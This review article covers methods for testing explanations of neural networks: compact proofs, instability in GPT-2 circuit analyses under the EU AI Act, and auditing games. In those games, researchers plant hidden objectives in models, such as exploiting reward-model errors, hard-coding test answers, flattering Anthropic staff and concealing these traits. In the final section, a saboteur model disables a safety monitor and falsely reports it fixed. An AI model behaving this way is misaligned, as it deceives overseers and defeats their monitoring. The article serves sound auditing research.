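| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change has the same kind of effect on both networks, though the sizes differ. ReLU of a number is half the number plus half its absolute value. In the ρ-set algorithm, the first halves cancel when the network adds up its neurons, so replacing ReLU with the absolute value doubles the scores. This lowers the loss of any network that is already nearly always right.

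Wu and colleagues conclude that an intervention can provide strong evidence against an explanation but may provide only weak evidence for it. The strength of the support depends on what rival explanations predict. The price-comparison swaps were informative because the four hypotheses about Alpaca predicted different outcomes. In the group multiplication case, the researchers had derived predictions from cosets without checking whether another algorithm would produce the same results.

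### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues then compared the explanations using compact proofs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The idea is that someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input.

The method uses a program called a verifier, which receives the network's weights and an explanation. For the permutation networks, it works as follows:

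1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the idealised network's margin, which is the gap between the score of the right answer and the best wrong one.
3. For each input, it calculates the most by which the differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce that margin.
4. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must answer these correctly, so their share of all inputs is a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

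In the three-object example, the margin is 3. If the real network's differences could reduce it by at most 2, the network still gives the right answer. If they could reduce it by 4, the verifier doesn't count that input, even though the network may well get it right.

The ρ-set explanation saves time at step 2 because, in the idealised network, changing the question only changes which wrong answer gets which score. The scores in the example are always 4, 1, 1, −2, −2 and −2, so computing the margin for one question gives it for all 36.

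Researchers judge the program by its speed and its tightness, which is how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the real accuracy. Both are necessary, because a program could find the exact accuracy without using any explanation of the network by slowly trying every input, or finish instantly and never be wrong by always reporting 0%. A faster program also gives a shorter proof, since the proof is a record of the program's steps. *Evaluating Explanations* therefore treats compact proofs as a way to measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

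Gross and colleagues first tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. Checking every input took about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. A verifier that used part of their explanation guaranteed at least 95.3% accuracy with about $2^{25}$ operations, about four million times fewer. Verifiers that relied on more of the explanation were faster, but most guaranteed 70% or less, because the explanation didn't match the networks perfectly.

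### Results on 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects and ran three verifiers on each:

| Verifier | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | Not reported |
| ρ-set explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The ρ-set verifier's average was 50.4% because it guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks and 0% for about half. For those 45, it was about three times as fast as trying every input. The researchers inspected the networks and found that a different 45 departed from the explanation. In some, the neurons didn't share one set of values, and in others some pairs of points had no neuron. The guarantee averaged 91.7% for the other 55.

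All 100 networks had passed the earlier tests, which checked that their neurons used single representations and were nearly constant on cosets. The researchers learned only from the failed proofs that they didn't understand half of their networks.

The 0% for cosets is weaker evidence than it looks. Wu and colleagues wrote that verifier, and turning an informal explanation into a program requires choices. Where the coset explanation left something open, they assumed the worst, and they acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been too harsh. A low guarantee can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, that it is incomplete, or that somebody could have written a better verifier. The comparison would have been fairer if Stander and colleagues had written the verifier for their own explanation.

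### Why a false explanation can't raise the score

Write $V(\theta,\pi)$ for the accuracy that the verifier guarantees for a network with weights $\theta$ when it receives the explanation $\pi$, and $\alpha(\theta)$ for the network's true accuracy. A verifier is sound if

$$V(\theta,\pi)\le\alpha(\theta)\quad\text{for every }\pi.$$

The condition covers every explanation, including careless and dishonest ones. If somebody submits the coset structure of a different network, the idealised network will be far from the real one, so the possible reduction in step 3 will exceed the margin and the guarantee will drop towards zero. Nor can somebody just assert that the network is 100% accurate, because a sound verifier never relies on unchecked claims.

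Interchange interventions have no such protection, because an analyst can raise IIA by allowing a more flexible mapping, choosing easier inputs, or reporting the best of many attempts. Wu and colleagues also reported the best of several attempts, since their automatic procedure for labelling neurons was unreliable, but this was harmless because every attempt gave a valid guarantee.

In an audit, then, the person who proposes the explanation doesn't have to be impartial. An auditor who trusted the verifier could rely on the resulting number even if the developer wrote the explanation, so a sound verifier could guard against a developer that wants a favourable finding.

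### What the guarantee covers

The number is a guarantee about accuracy, and the explanation is only a means of reaching it, so two incompatible explanations could both lead to valid guarantees for the same network. Wu and colleagues regard a tight, fast proof as strong evidence for an explanation, because a badly wrong one seems unlikely to save so much work. This inference is reasonable, but the verifier doesn't prove it.

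The method also needs an exact definition of success. For permutations, mathematics determines the right answer to every question. Gross and colleagues note that the same approach works for any formally specified property, but an auditor looking for a hidden objective usually has no formula for it. A developer could also choose which property to prove, and a sound proof of an irrelevant property would not reassure a careful reader. The method can fail even for a closely related property. When Wu and colleagues tried to bound the networks' loss instead of their accuracy, they got no useful result.

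The networks studied so far have been tiny. Trying all 14,400 inputs takes about two seconds, so nobody needed a proof to measure their accuracy. Results also vary with the group. The researchers judged by inspection that the ρ-set explanation failed for 48% of networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five.

Larger networks present two further obstacles. First, the verifier must assume the worst about every part of a network that the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues found that these worst cases multiply from one component to the next until the guarantee is worthless, even if the actual errors are small. Second, researchers wrote all the earlier proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main barrier to using the method on larger models. That paper proposes building proofs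 from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network trained to break a model's internal state into simpler features. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) automates a different task, finding circuits that provably behave like the full network over a whole range of inputs, but it depends on verification software that can't yet handle the most advanced models.

### Comparing networks without stating the algorithm

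In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, without writing down what that algorithm is. They count two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list all those networks, so the researchers generate a sample. They alter components of network A that don't affect its behaviour on the task, producing a variant that should still use A's algorithm. They then measure how well a linear function can translate between the internal states of different networks, and check whether A is closer to its own variant than to network B. They repeat this many times, also swapping A and B. The score is 0 if a network is always closer to its own variant, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, which means the test can't distinguish A from B.

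To calibrate the test, the researchers wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its entries. They converted each program into 100 different transformers. Scores were high between transformers built from the same program, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflects how closely related two algorithms are.

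They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on naming the recipient of a gift. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits, and the scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. The largest Pythia model, with 2.8 billion parameters, matched the one with 160 million. An auditor might therefore study the small model and apply the findings to the large one. Some results were harder to explain, such as a raised score between the 160-million-parameter Pythia and the medium-sized GPT-2.

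This reduces the influence of whoever proposes the algorithm, but some choices remain. To make the variants, Sun and Toneva had to know which components don't matter, and for the language models they relied on circuits published by other researchers. Their mathematical guarantees assume that the relevant information is available through linear functions. The guarantees also weaken when an algorithm's description is so general that very different networks fit it. An auditor also can't tell from a high score what the shared algorithm is. Two models with the same hidden objective could match perfectly, so the auditor would still need a reference model already examined by other means.

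## One GPT-2 circuit analysis and the regulatory statements drawn from it

Sun and Toneva kept their analysis fixed and compared different networks. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Ajay Pravin Mahale instead kept one network and one task and ran the analysis in thousands of defensible ways. Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of the same model. Two accounts picked at random differed 73.2% of the time.

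### What EU law asks for

A company might write these accounts under the EU AI Act, which places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains both definitions.

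Providers of high-risk systems must write technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what goes in it. Under point 2(b), providers must describe the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices, and the goal the system is meant to optimise. Under point 2(e), they must assess the technical measures deployers need to interpret the system's outputs.

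According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can demand an explanation if a deployer used a high-risk system's output to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them and that they believe harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026. The passages Mahale relies on are unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July. However, National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, gives the delay as 16 months. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, which describes the deal lawmakers reached in May, gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

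Neither provision mentions circuits. "General logic" appears in a list of design specifications, so a provider might reasonably answer by describing the architecture and the training goal. Mahale reads the Act as requiring an account of how the system reaches its decisions, which is more than the wording of Annex IV demands. Nobody has to file anything about GPT-2, so the study is best understood as a test of what would happen if companies used circuits as evidence.

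### 18,480 ways to run one analysis

Mahale studied the smallest GPT-2 on the familiar task of naming the recipient of a gift. The model has 32,491 connections as Mahale's software counts them. Mahale identified seven choices an analyst must make and took every option from a published implementation.

| Choice | Options | What the analyst decides |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery objective | 7 | Which measure of the output the search uses to score connections |
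| Ablation | 7 | What replaces the signal on a removed connection |
| Corrupted prompts | 4 | How to alter the prompts that supply replacement signals |
| Evaluation metric | 4 | How to score a finished circuit |
| Threshold | 3 | What score is good enough |
| Prompt variant | 2 | Which version of the prompts to use |
| Random seed | 5 | Which prompts to sample |

An analysis specification is one full set of these choices. Only five of the seven ablations use corrupted prompts, so there are $5\times4+2=22$ combinations of ablation and corrupted prompts. The plan therefore included $7\times22\times2\times5=1{,}540$ searches. Applying four metrics and three thresholds to each gives 18,480 specifications.

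One of the seven objectives crashed on every run because of an error in the software library. Mahale did not fix the error because the library was part of what the study was testing. Of the remaining 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold and 8,279 did not.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into the kind of statement that might go into the documentation. The main version reports whether the early, middle or late layers dominate the circuit and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. A finer version adds which part of the prompt matters most. A separate set of statements, written for people affected by a decision, begins with that part of the prompt.

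This program takes the place of a high-level hypothesis, because it determines which features of a circuit count as an explanation and which differences between circuits count as disagreement. Mahale wrote the program and calls it the part of the paper most open to criticism. The study didn't use a language model to write the statements, because variation in the model's output would have mixed with variation between the circuits.

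Mahale registered the plan before the main run by posting a timestamped version in a public repository. The plan fixed the program, the exclusion rules and the thresholds for each conclusion. It also included two draft abstracts, one for each possible result, so that neither result could be presented as a surprise afterwards.

### How often the statements differed

The main measure is the chance that two different specifications lead to different statements. If $n_c$ specifications lead to statement $c$, and $N$ is the total, then

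$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

$F$ is 0 if every specification gives the same statement. With nine possible statements, it can't go much above 0.89, which is the value when all nine are equally common. Mahale had registered 0.20 as the level above which the evidence would count as unstable, and the result was 0.732. This is how the 7,561 statements were distributed:

| Dominant layers | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
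|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Middle | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Late | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

The most common statement is that the behaviour occurs in the early layers, and the second most common is that it occurs in the late layers. A regulator who received both would have contradictory accounts of the same model doing the same task.

The circuits themselves differed even more. Half of all pairs shared 4% or less of their combined connections. The average overlap was 14%, about 45 times what random circuits of typical size would share.

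The categories affect the result, but no version that Mahale tried made the disagreement small. When Mahale moved the boundaries between the size classes, $F$ stayed between 0.70 and 0.77. When the statement named only the dominant layers, 57.3% of pairs still differed. The vaguest statement for affected people has only two possible values, and 39.5% of pairs differed on it.

Requiring every analyst to make one of the seven choices the same way didn't solve the problem either. Fixing the evaluation metric helped most, but it still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement. Fixing any one of the other six left at least 70% in disagreement. A regulator could easily standardise the wrong choice, because the ablation and the corrupted prompts accounted for most of the variation in circuit size, but fixing either of them changed the statements very little.

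The discarded specifications make the 59.4% figure harder to interpret. Only 13 of 3,960 specifications failed to produce a circuit under comprehensiveness, which measures what the model loses without the circuit, while 78% failed under sufficiency, which measures what the circuit can do alone. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the surviving specifications instead of the planned 25%, and for about 77% of the pairs that share a metric. The 59.4% figure mostly describes disagreement among analysts who all use comprehensiveness.

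### How much of this is circuit size

Much of the contradiction between "early" and "late" comes from comparing very large circuits with very small ones. About two-thirds of the specifications behind the most common statement produced circuits of 10,000 connections, almost a third of the network. A third of all specifications produced circuits of ten connections.

Calling a circuit of 10,000 connections "early" may not mean much, because even 1,000 connections chosen at random involve all 156 of the model's components. Random selections of that size always lead to the same statement.

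Mahale therefore removed size from the statement, leaving only the dominant layers, and compared only circuits of equal size. Disagreement fell to 27.1% (95% interval 25.5% to 28.6%), which is the fairest single number in the study and still above the registered 20%.

It is also an average over very different cases. Circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 connections never led to different statements. Among circuits of 2,000 or fewer, the main version of the statement differed in 34% to 58% of equal-sized pairs, depending on the size. These higher figures are more relevant to researchers, who usually want small circuits because a person can't follow a diagram with thousands of connections.

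The searches did find real structure in the model. With size held fixed, statements based on discovered circuits differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random selections of the same sizes. This advantage comes entirely from circuits of up to 200 connections. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, random selections agreed more often than discovered circuits, but only because the random selections included nearly every part of the model.

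The study has one author and covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a second run on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters but hasn't carried it out. The options also come from a single software library, so Mahale considers the measured disagreement a lower bound. However, adding other published methods could instead reduce the disagreement if they tended to produce the most common statement.

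### Whether different circuits are different mechanisms

The XOR networks had already shown that many explanations can fit one network. One could reply that Mahale's circuits are all partial views of a single mechanism, so their differences don't matter. The best evidence for this view comes from the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted for copying rare and common words.

They call the pattern "phantom specialization". In their largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits extracted for words of the same frequency. Yet a circuit did as well on the data used to extract another circuit as on its own data. Connections that the search had selected for only one frequency group helped 81–97% as much with the other groups as with their own.

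They attribute this to redundancy. If a signal can take several routes through the network, a search that removes unnecessary connections one at a time keeps one route and drops the rest. A small change in the inputs can change which route it keeps.

The small networks they trained on two separate rules gave the opposite result. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated whether the network should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In the six networks that used separate components for the two rules, connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

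Mahale replies that the GPT-2 circuits aren't interchangeable in this way, because they don't get the same prompts right. Two circuits agreed (both right or both wrong) on 60.3% of prompts on average. But circuits with nothing in common also agree on some prompts by chance, so Mahale used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two circuits' mistakes were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.015, which means chance alone would have produced about 59.7% agreement. It stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size.

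This reply is weaker than it looks because the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, roughly what guessing between the two names would achieve. Two circuits that perform at chance will have a kappa near zero, but this is no evidence that they use different mechanisms, because neither one does the task. Mahale's search methods score each connection separately, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that such methods often produce small circuits that don't work. At sizes where their preferred method recovered 79–99% of the model's accuracy, one of these faster methods recovered only 2–15% in the four larger models.

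Mahale's largest circuits do work, with about 95% accuracy, but a low kappa doesn't show that they use different mechanisms either. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found kappas near zero between circuits extracted for words of the same frequency, but still count those circuits as one computation because each works on the other's data. When two circuits are nearly always right, kappa depends on whether their few mistakes coincide, and those mistakes may be borderline cases where any small change would change the result.

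Mahale measured agreement with kappa, which is only meaningful if both circuits answered the same prompts. The random seed in this study changes which prompts the analyst samples, and the paper doesn't state whether every circuit was scored on a common set. If circuits with different seeds answered different prompts, their kappa would be near zero regardless of what they computed.

So the reply shows that an auditor can't assume these circuits are interchangeable, but it doesn't show that they represent different mechanisms. A better test would keep only circuits that do the task well and try each one on the inputs used to find the others, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did.

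Even if there were only one mechanism, the statements would still be unreliable. They are about where in the model the behaviour happens, and if the model has redundancy, a search could find it in more than one place. An analyst who reported only "early layers" would be describing one of several routes, and a second analyst could truthfully report "late layers".

### Variation from the data and the settings

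More data would help if the disagreement came from sampling noise. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as a statistical estimate and measures how much it varies, using GPT-2 and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on three tasks.

Most circuit searches begin by scoring each connection. The analyst runs the model on a normal prompt but gives one connection the signal it would carry on a corrupted prompt. The change in the output is the connection's score. Computing every score exactly is slow, so analysts usually estimate the scores from gradients and average them over many prompts.

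In GPT-2, even the exact scores often had a standard deviation across prompts close to half the mean, and the fast estimates often had one larger than the mean. A search then keeps the connections whose average score is above some cutoff, so small changes in the averages can produce a very different circuit.

The researchers resampled each dataset 100 times and repeated the search. Pairs of the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56, measured as the connections they shared divided by the distinct connections in either circuit. The Llama circuits varied more than the GPT-2 circuits, so the problem isn't confined to one old model.

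The search settings could matter even more than the data. In one task, a Llama model had to continue a sentence with a later year than the one mentioned. Changing how the search averaged scores and what it substituted for removed signals reduced the circuit for this task from 28 connections to 10, and the two circuits shared only three connections. Each circuit's answer differed from the full model's on about 20% of inputs, so the error rates gave no reason to prefer either circuit.

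Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-uniqueness, which would remain even with unlimited data. Better estimates or more prompts could reduce the instability. Mahale's results suggest that more prompts wouldn't make the regulatory statements much more stable, since fixing the random seed lowered disagreement only from 73.2% to 73.1%. The statements are much coarser than the circuits, so they can stay the same when individual connections change. They changed mainly with the analyst's choice of method.

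Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings. Their own average was 0.56, well below that threshold. An analyst could meet this standard with one fixed method and still disagree with an analyst who used another method.

### A rule for filing

Mahale's proposed rule sets a standard for the statement instead of the circuit. The company filing a statement would follow these steps:

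1. List the choices involved in the analysis and the defensible options for each, with a citation for every option.
2. Publish the program that turns circuits into statements.
3. Run all the specifications and count how many lead to each statement.
4. Calculate the share of the commonest statement, $\pi^*=\max_c n_c/N$.
5. File the statement only if $\pi^*\ge 1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerance for disagreement.

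The company would also report $F$, how many specifications it discarded under each option, and how the results change when it holds factors such as circuit size fixed.

The GPT-2 statement fails by a wide margin. Its share is $3{,}107/7{,}561=0.411$, and even the loosest tolerance that Mahale considered, $\alpha=0.20$, requires 0.80. Suppose instead that 850 of 1,000 specifications lead to "late layers, sparse" and the other 150 all lead to "early layers, distributed". The share is then 0.85, so the statement passes at $\alpha=0.20$ but fails at $\alpha=0.10$.

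In that passing example, two analysts picked at random would still disagree 25.5% of the time, above the 20% limit Mahale had registered for $F$. A statement can therefore pass the filing rule and still count as unstable by the study's other standard, so a regulator would have to decide which standard matters.

The rule is practical because regulators don't need to know which method is correct. They only need to check that the company listed a reasonable range of methods and reported how far the results agreed. But methods can agree without being accurate. All 2,067 specifications that produced circuits of 10,000 connections led to the same statement, a perfect agreement score of 1, and random circuits of that size also agree perfectly. The rule would be safer if it also required a comparison with random circuits, which Mahale ran but didn't include in the steps.

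The share also depends on which specifications are counted in $N$. Mahale leaves out those that produced no circuit. If they were counted as supporting no statement, the most common statement's share would fall from 41.1% to 19.6%. Adding more versions of one method would give that method more weight. The company makes the list of specifications, so it could improve its chances by keeping the list narrow.

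The compute required could be another obstacle. Counting statements takes little compute once the circuits exist, but this study needed 1,320 completed searches on a very small model. A company with a much larger model would probably have to test fewer options, and someone would have to decide which to drop.

### Shared standards for auditors

A list of defensible methods would be more credible if researchers had agreed on it beforehand. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls on the field to develop such standards. Its main example is the dispute over networks that combine permutations. It argues that someone deciding whether to use AI in medicine or finance can't wait for a third paper to settle such a conflict.

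They propose, first, a public platform where researchers can post failed replications, small corrections and partial results, which now tend to get lost in chat servers and social media threads. Second, researchers would use the platform to debate guidelines, citing experiments for and against each one, and professional auditors could then adopt those that held up. Third, software would record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If one turned out to be wrong, the software would mark the claim as doubtful and alert anyone following it. AI agents could help trace these links, with people checking their work.

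Their example guidelines are general: testing a method on random models, reporting negative cases as well as favourable ones, and trying several sets of prompts to see how much the results change. Mahale presents the filing rule as an answer to their call, and the two proposals fit together reasonably well. Under the filing rule alone, the company decides which specifications are defensible, but with public guidelines a regulator could compare the company's list with one the company didn't write.

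Lan and colleagues expect some researchers to object that if an intervention makes a model behave well, nobody needs a standard for explaining why. They answer that somebody still has to define "well" and check that the tests resemble real use. They also address the worry that standards would discourage new methods, arguing that guidelines should set only minimum requirements and stay open to revision. They warn against treating a completed checklist as proof that a study is right.

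The platform is still only a plan and has no users. Lan and colleagues leave open who would govern the guidelines, how anyone would enforce them, and how auditors could apply them to the largest models, where exhaustive testing requires too many resources.

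## How auditors form hypotheses in games with planted objectives

Nobody could check which of Mahale's nine statements about GPT-2 was right, because nobody knew how the model did the task. An auditing game avoids this problem. One team of researchers, the red team, trains a model to have a hidden objective or behaviour. Other researchers, the blue teams, investigate the model without knowing what the red team planted. The red team can then score their answers because it already knows the right hypothesis.

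### A model that exploited its graders

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second AI, called the reward model, learns to imitate human ratings, and the chatbot learns to give responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the chatbot can learn to exploit them.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game based on this weakness. The red team invented 52 reward-model errors, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even one for an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented the errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them, and it also exploited the other five. The only thing the 52 behaviours had in common was that, according to the documents, reward models gave them high scores, so the red team concluded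 that the model was pursuing high scores in general. They also trained it never to admit this goal.

Four blue teams investigated, with different levels of access to the model and its training data. After some open-ended work, the red team told them one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause, along with a list of other bad things the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to say that the model exploited systematic errors in reward models and list all 52 behaviours. The red team revealed part of the answer by asking this question, since it implied that several behaviours shared a single cause.

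### Where the right hypothesis came from

Anthropic's summary lists the teams' tactics but doesn't match them to teams. Some auditors chatted with the model and listed its odd behaviors. Some asked it to rate its own personality, and it rated its sycophancy 8.5 out of 10. Some used prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer for it. When they began the answer with a "hidden scratchpad", the model sometimes then wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

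Some of these clues narrowed the possibilities more than others. The sycophancy score, for instance, would also fit a model that flatters its users, which is a different fault from the planted one.

Three of the four teams won. Their breakthrough was finding the small set of training documents that described the errors. After that, they could read the full list or ask the model what it knew about reward models. The correct hypothesis was already written down in the training data, and the auditors' main task was to find it.

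The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks a model's internal state into features that are easier for people to interpret than neurons. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and browsed the active features until it found one that responded most strongly to texts about errors in reward models.

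Anthropic later found that this method, which had first looked like a way to extract knowledge the model was hiding, wasn't needed to find the documents. An ordinary search of the training data by meaning, using the same sentence, returned the same documents because both they and the sentence were about AI systems behaving in unintended ways.

The SAE did better when the auditor started from a symptom. Searching the data for a chocolate omelette recipe finds only other recipes. But while the model was writing such a recipe, features for reward model errors were active alongside the features for cooking. The researchers switched the error features on and off and confirmed that these features helped cause the model to add chocolate.

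The only team that failed had no access to the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success relied heavily on this access. That is plausible given how the other teams succeeded, but the evidence is one team's failure, and the teams also differed in their access to the model. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between the four teams.

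People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), researchers therefore gave the same game to an AI agent with tools for chatting, searching the data and inspecting the model's features. The agent won 13% of the time and often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%, probably in part because different runs started with different guesses. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it may win less often on other models.

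In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model in a similar way. They found a feature that was active when the model showed several unrelated habits, including adding unnecessary decimal places, recommending films and reminding people to vote, and when it processed the documents about reward models. In the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to technical text, such as chemistry terms, so an auditor who named it from its behaviour there would probably have passed over it. The researchers already knew what they had planted and were unsure whether the feature would have helped a blue team.

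### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A game with one model can't show how well a method works in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, chose 14 behaviours and planted each in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others need a trigger. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic but treats everyone else normally, and another cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests.

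Two of the four copies learned the behaviour from 3,000 example conversations, and the other two learned it from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown it. The researchers then trained all four not to confess. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates evasive answers, for one copy in each pair. They used KTO, which also penalises confessions, for the other.

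The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers told it in its instructions that somebody had planted a specific misaligned behaviour in the model. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted up to ten guesses, and another model counted the run as a success if any of them captured the behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of 11,648 runs.

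One configuration was ordinary chat, and each of the others added a tool. One tool let the agent prefill the model's response, another had the model continue raw text outside the chat format, and a third had it write the user's next message. The "scaffolded" versions of these three tools used an auxiliary model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts at once. Another tool provided summaries from Petri, an automated auditor that tests models in a standard set of scenarios.

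The remaining five tools used the model's internal state. Two were steering vectors, which the researchers added to the state to make the model more honest or more likely to confess. The others were an SAE, a "logit lens" that shows which words the model would be most likely to output if its computation stopped partway through, and an "activation oracle", a language model trained to describe internal states in words.

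| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Text continuation, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Writing user messages, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

How the researchers trained a model affected the agent's success about as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and then with SFT, but 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations and then with KTO. On the second group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 added tools than with ordinary chat, and no added tool improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

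The tools that used internal state raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group. The average stayed at about 34% for models trained on conversations and then with SFT. For models trained with KTO, the tools lowered it by 3.5 points when the earlier training used documents and by 3.8 points when it used conversations.

Scaffolded text continuation reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on the two groups trained on conversations. As in the first game, the auditor did best when the training data described the behaviour, because a model trained on such documents may reproduce parts of them. The faults in a developer's real model may not come from such documents.

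### Evidence that didn't become a hypothesis

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, to see whether its output contained useful evidence. Some tools that did well on this test didn't help the agent, a pattern they call the tool-to-agent gap.

This was partly because the agent never tried plain text continuation in two-thirds of the runs where that tool was available. Scaffolding helped because it generated many varied prompts without relying on the agent to think of them.

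Other tools led the agent to the wrong hypothesis. Petri's scenarios are mostly about opportunities for sabotage, but few of the planted behaviours involve sabotage. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as before, and in half of these runs it used its questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. When the planted behaviour was withholding information from users who might harm animals, the agent found it in 60 of 64 runs with ordinary chat but in only 37 with Petri. Petri helped with a model that defers to users who are wrong, raising the number of successful runs from 17 to 41. Steering models towards honesty also misled the agent, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

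In some cases, the agent saw accurate evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. For the model that hard-codes test answers, the SAE returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and never tried a problem likely to trigger hard-coding. For a model that gets peppier as a conversation goes on, Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent reported sycophancy.

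The size of this gap depends on how the researchers measured the evidence. In one test, a judge that knew the planted behaviour decided whether each output pointed towards it. The researchers told the judge to consider what an uninformed auditor would notice, but clues are still easier to recognise when the judge knows the answer.

When the agent succeeded, it usually turned a vague lead into a specific comparison. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation, but only in conversations about particular laws. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified this in one of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and then with SFT. When it had SAE features about AI governance and criticism of government, it asked about AI policy and succeeded in eight runs. With the activation oracle, it succeeded in 14. These results may overstate how well the tools work, since this was one of 12 models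 that the researchers had used to tune them.

In another case, the agent had the model write user messages, and some of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and found the favouritism. With this tool, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one SFT version and 14 of 16 on the other.

### Five models, some of them saboteurs

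*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the auditor had the relevant hypothesis from the start. The researchers wanted to know whether Anthropic's usual audit would notice a model trying to sabotage the company. They trained three saboteurs and two harmless models, all based on a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work. Two saboteurs learned from mostly subtle examples of a model damaging that work, and the third learned from blatant ones. The researchers didn't train them to hide from auditors.

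The auditor was Samuel Bowman, a co-author who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits. He had to label each model as a saboteur or benign. Petri first produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 scenarios, and Bowman then had two hours to study the results.

He labelled all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return empty lists and reported that the problem was fixed.

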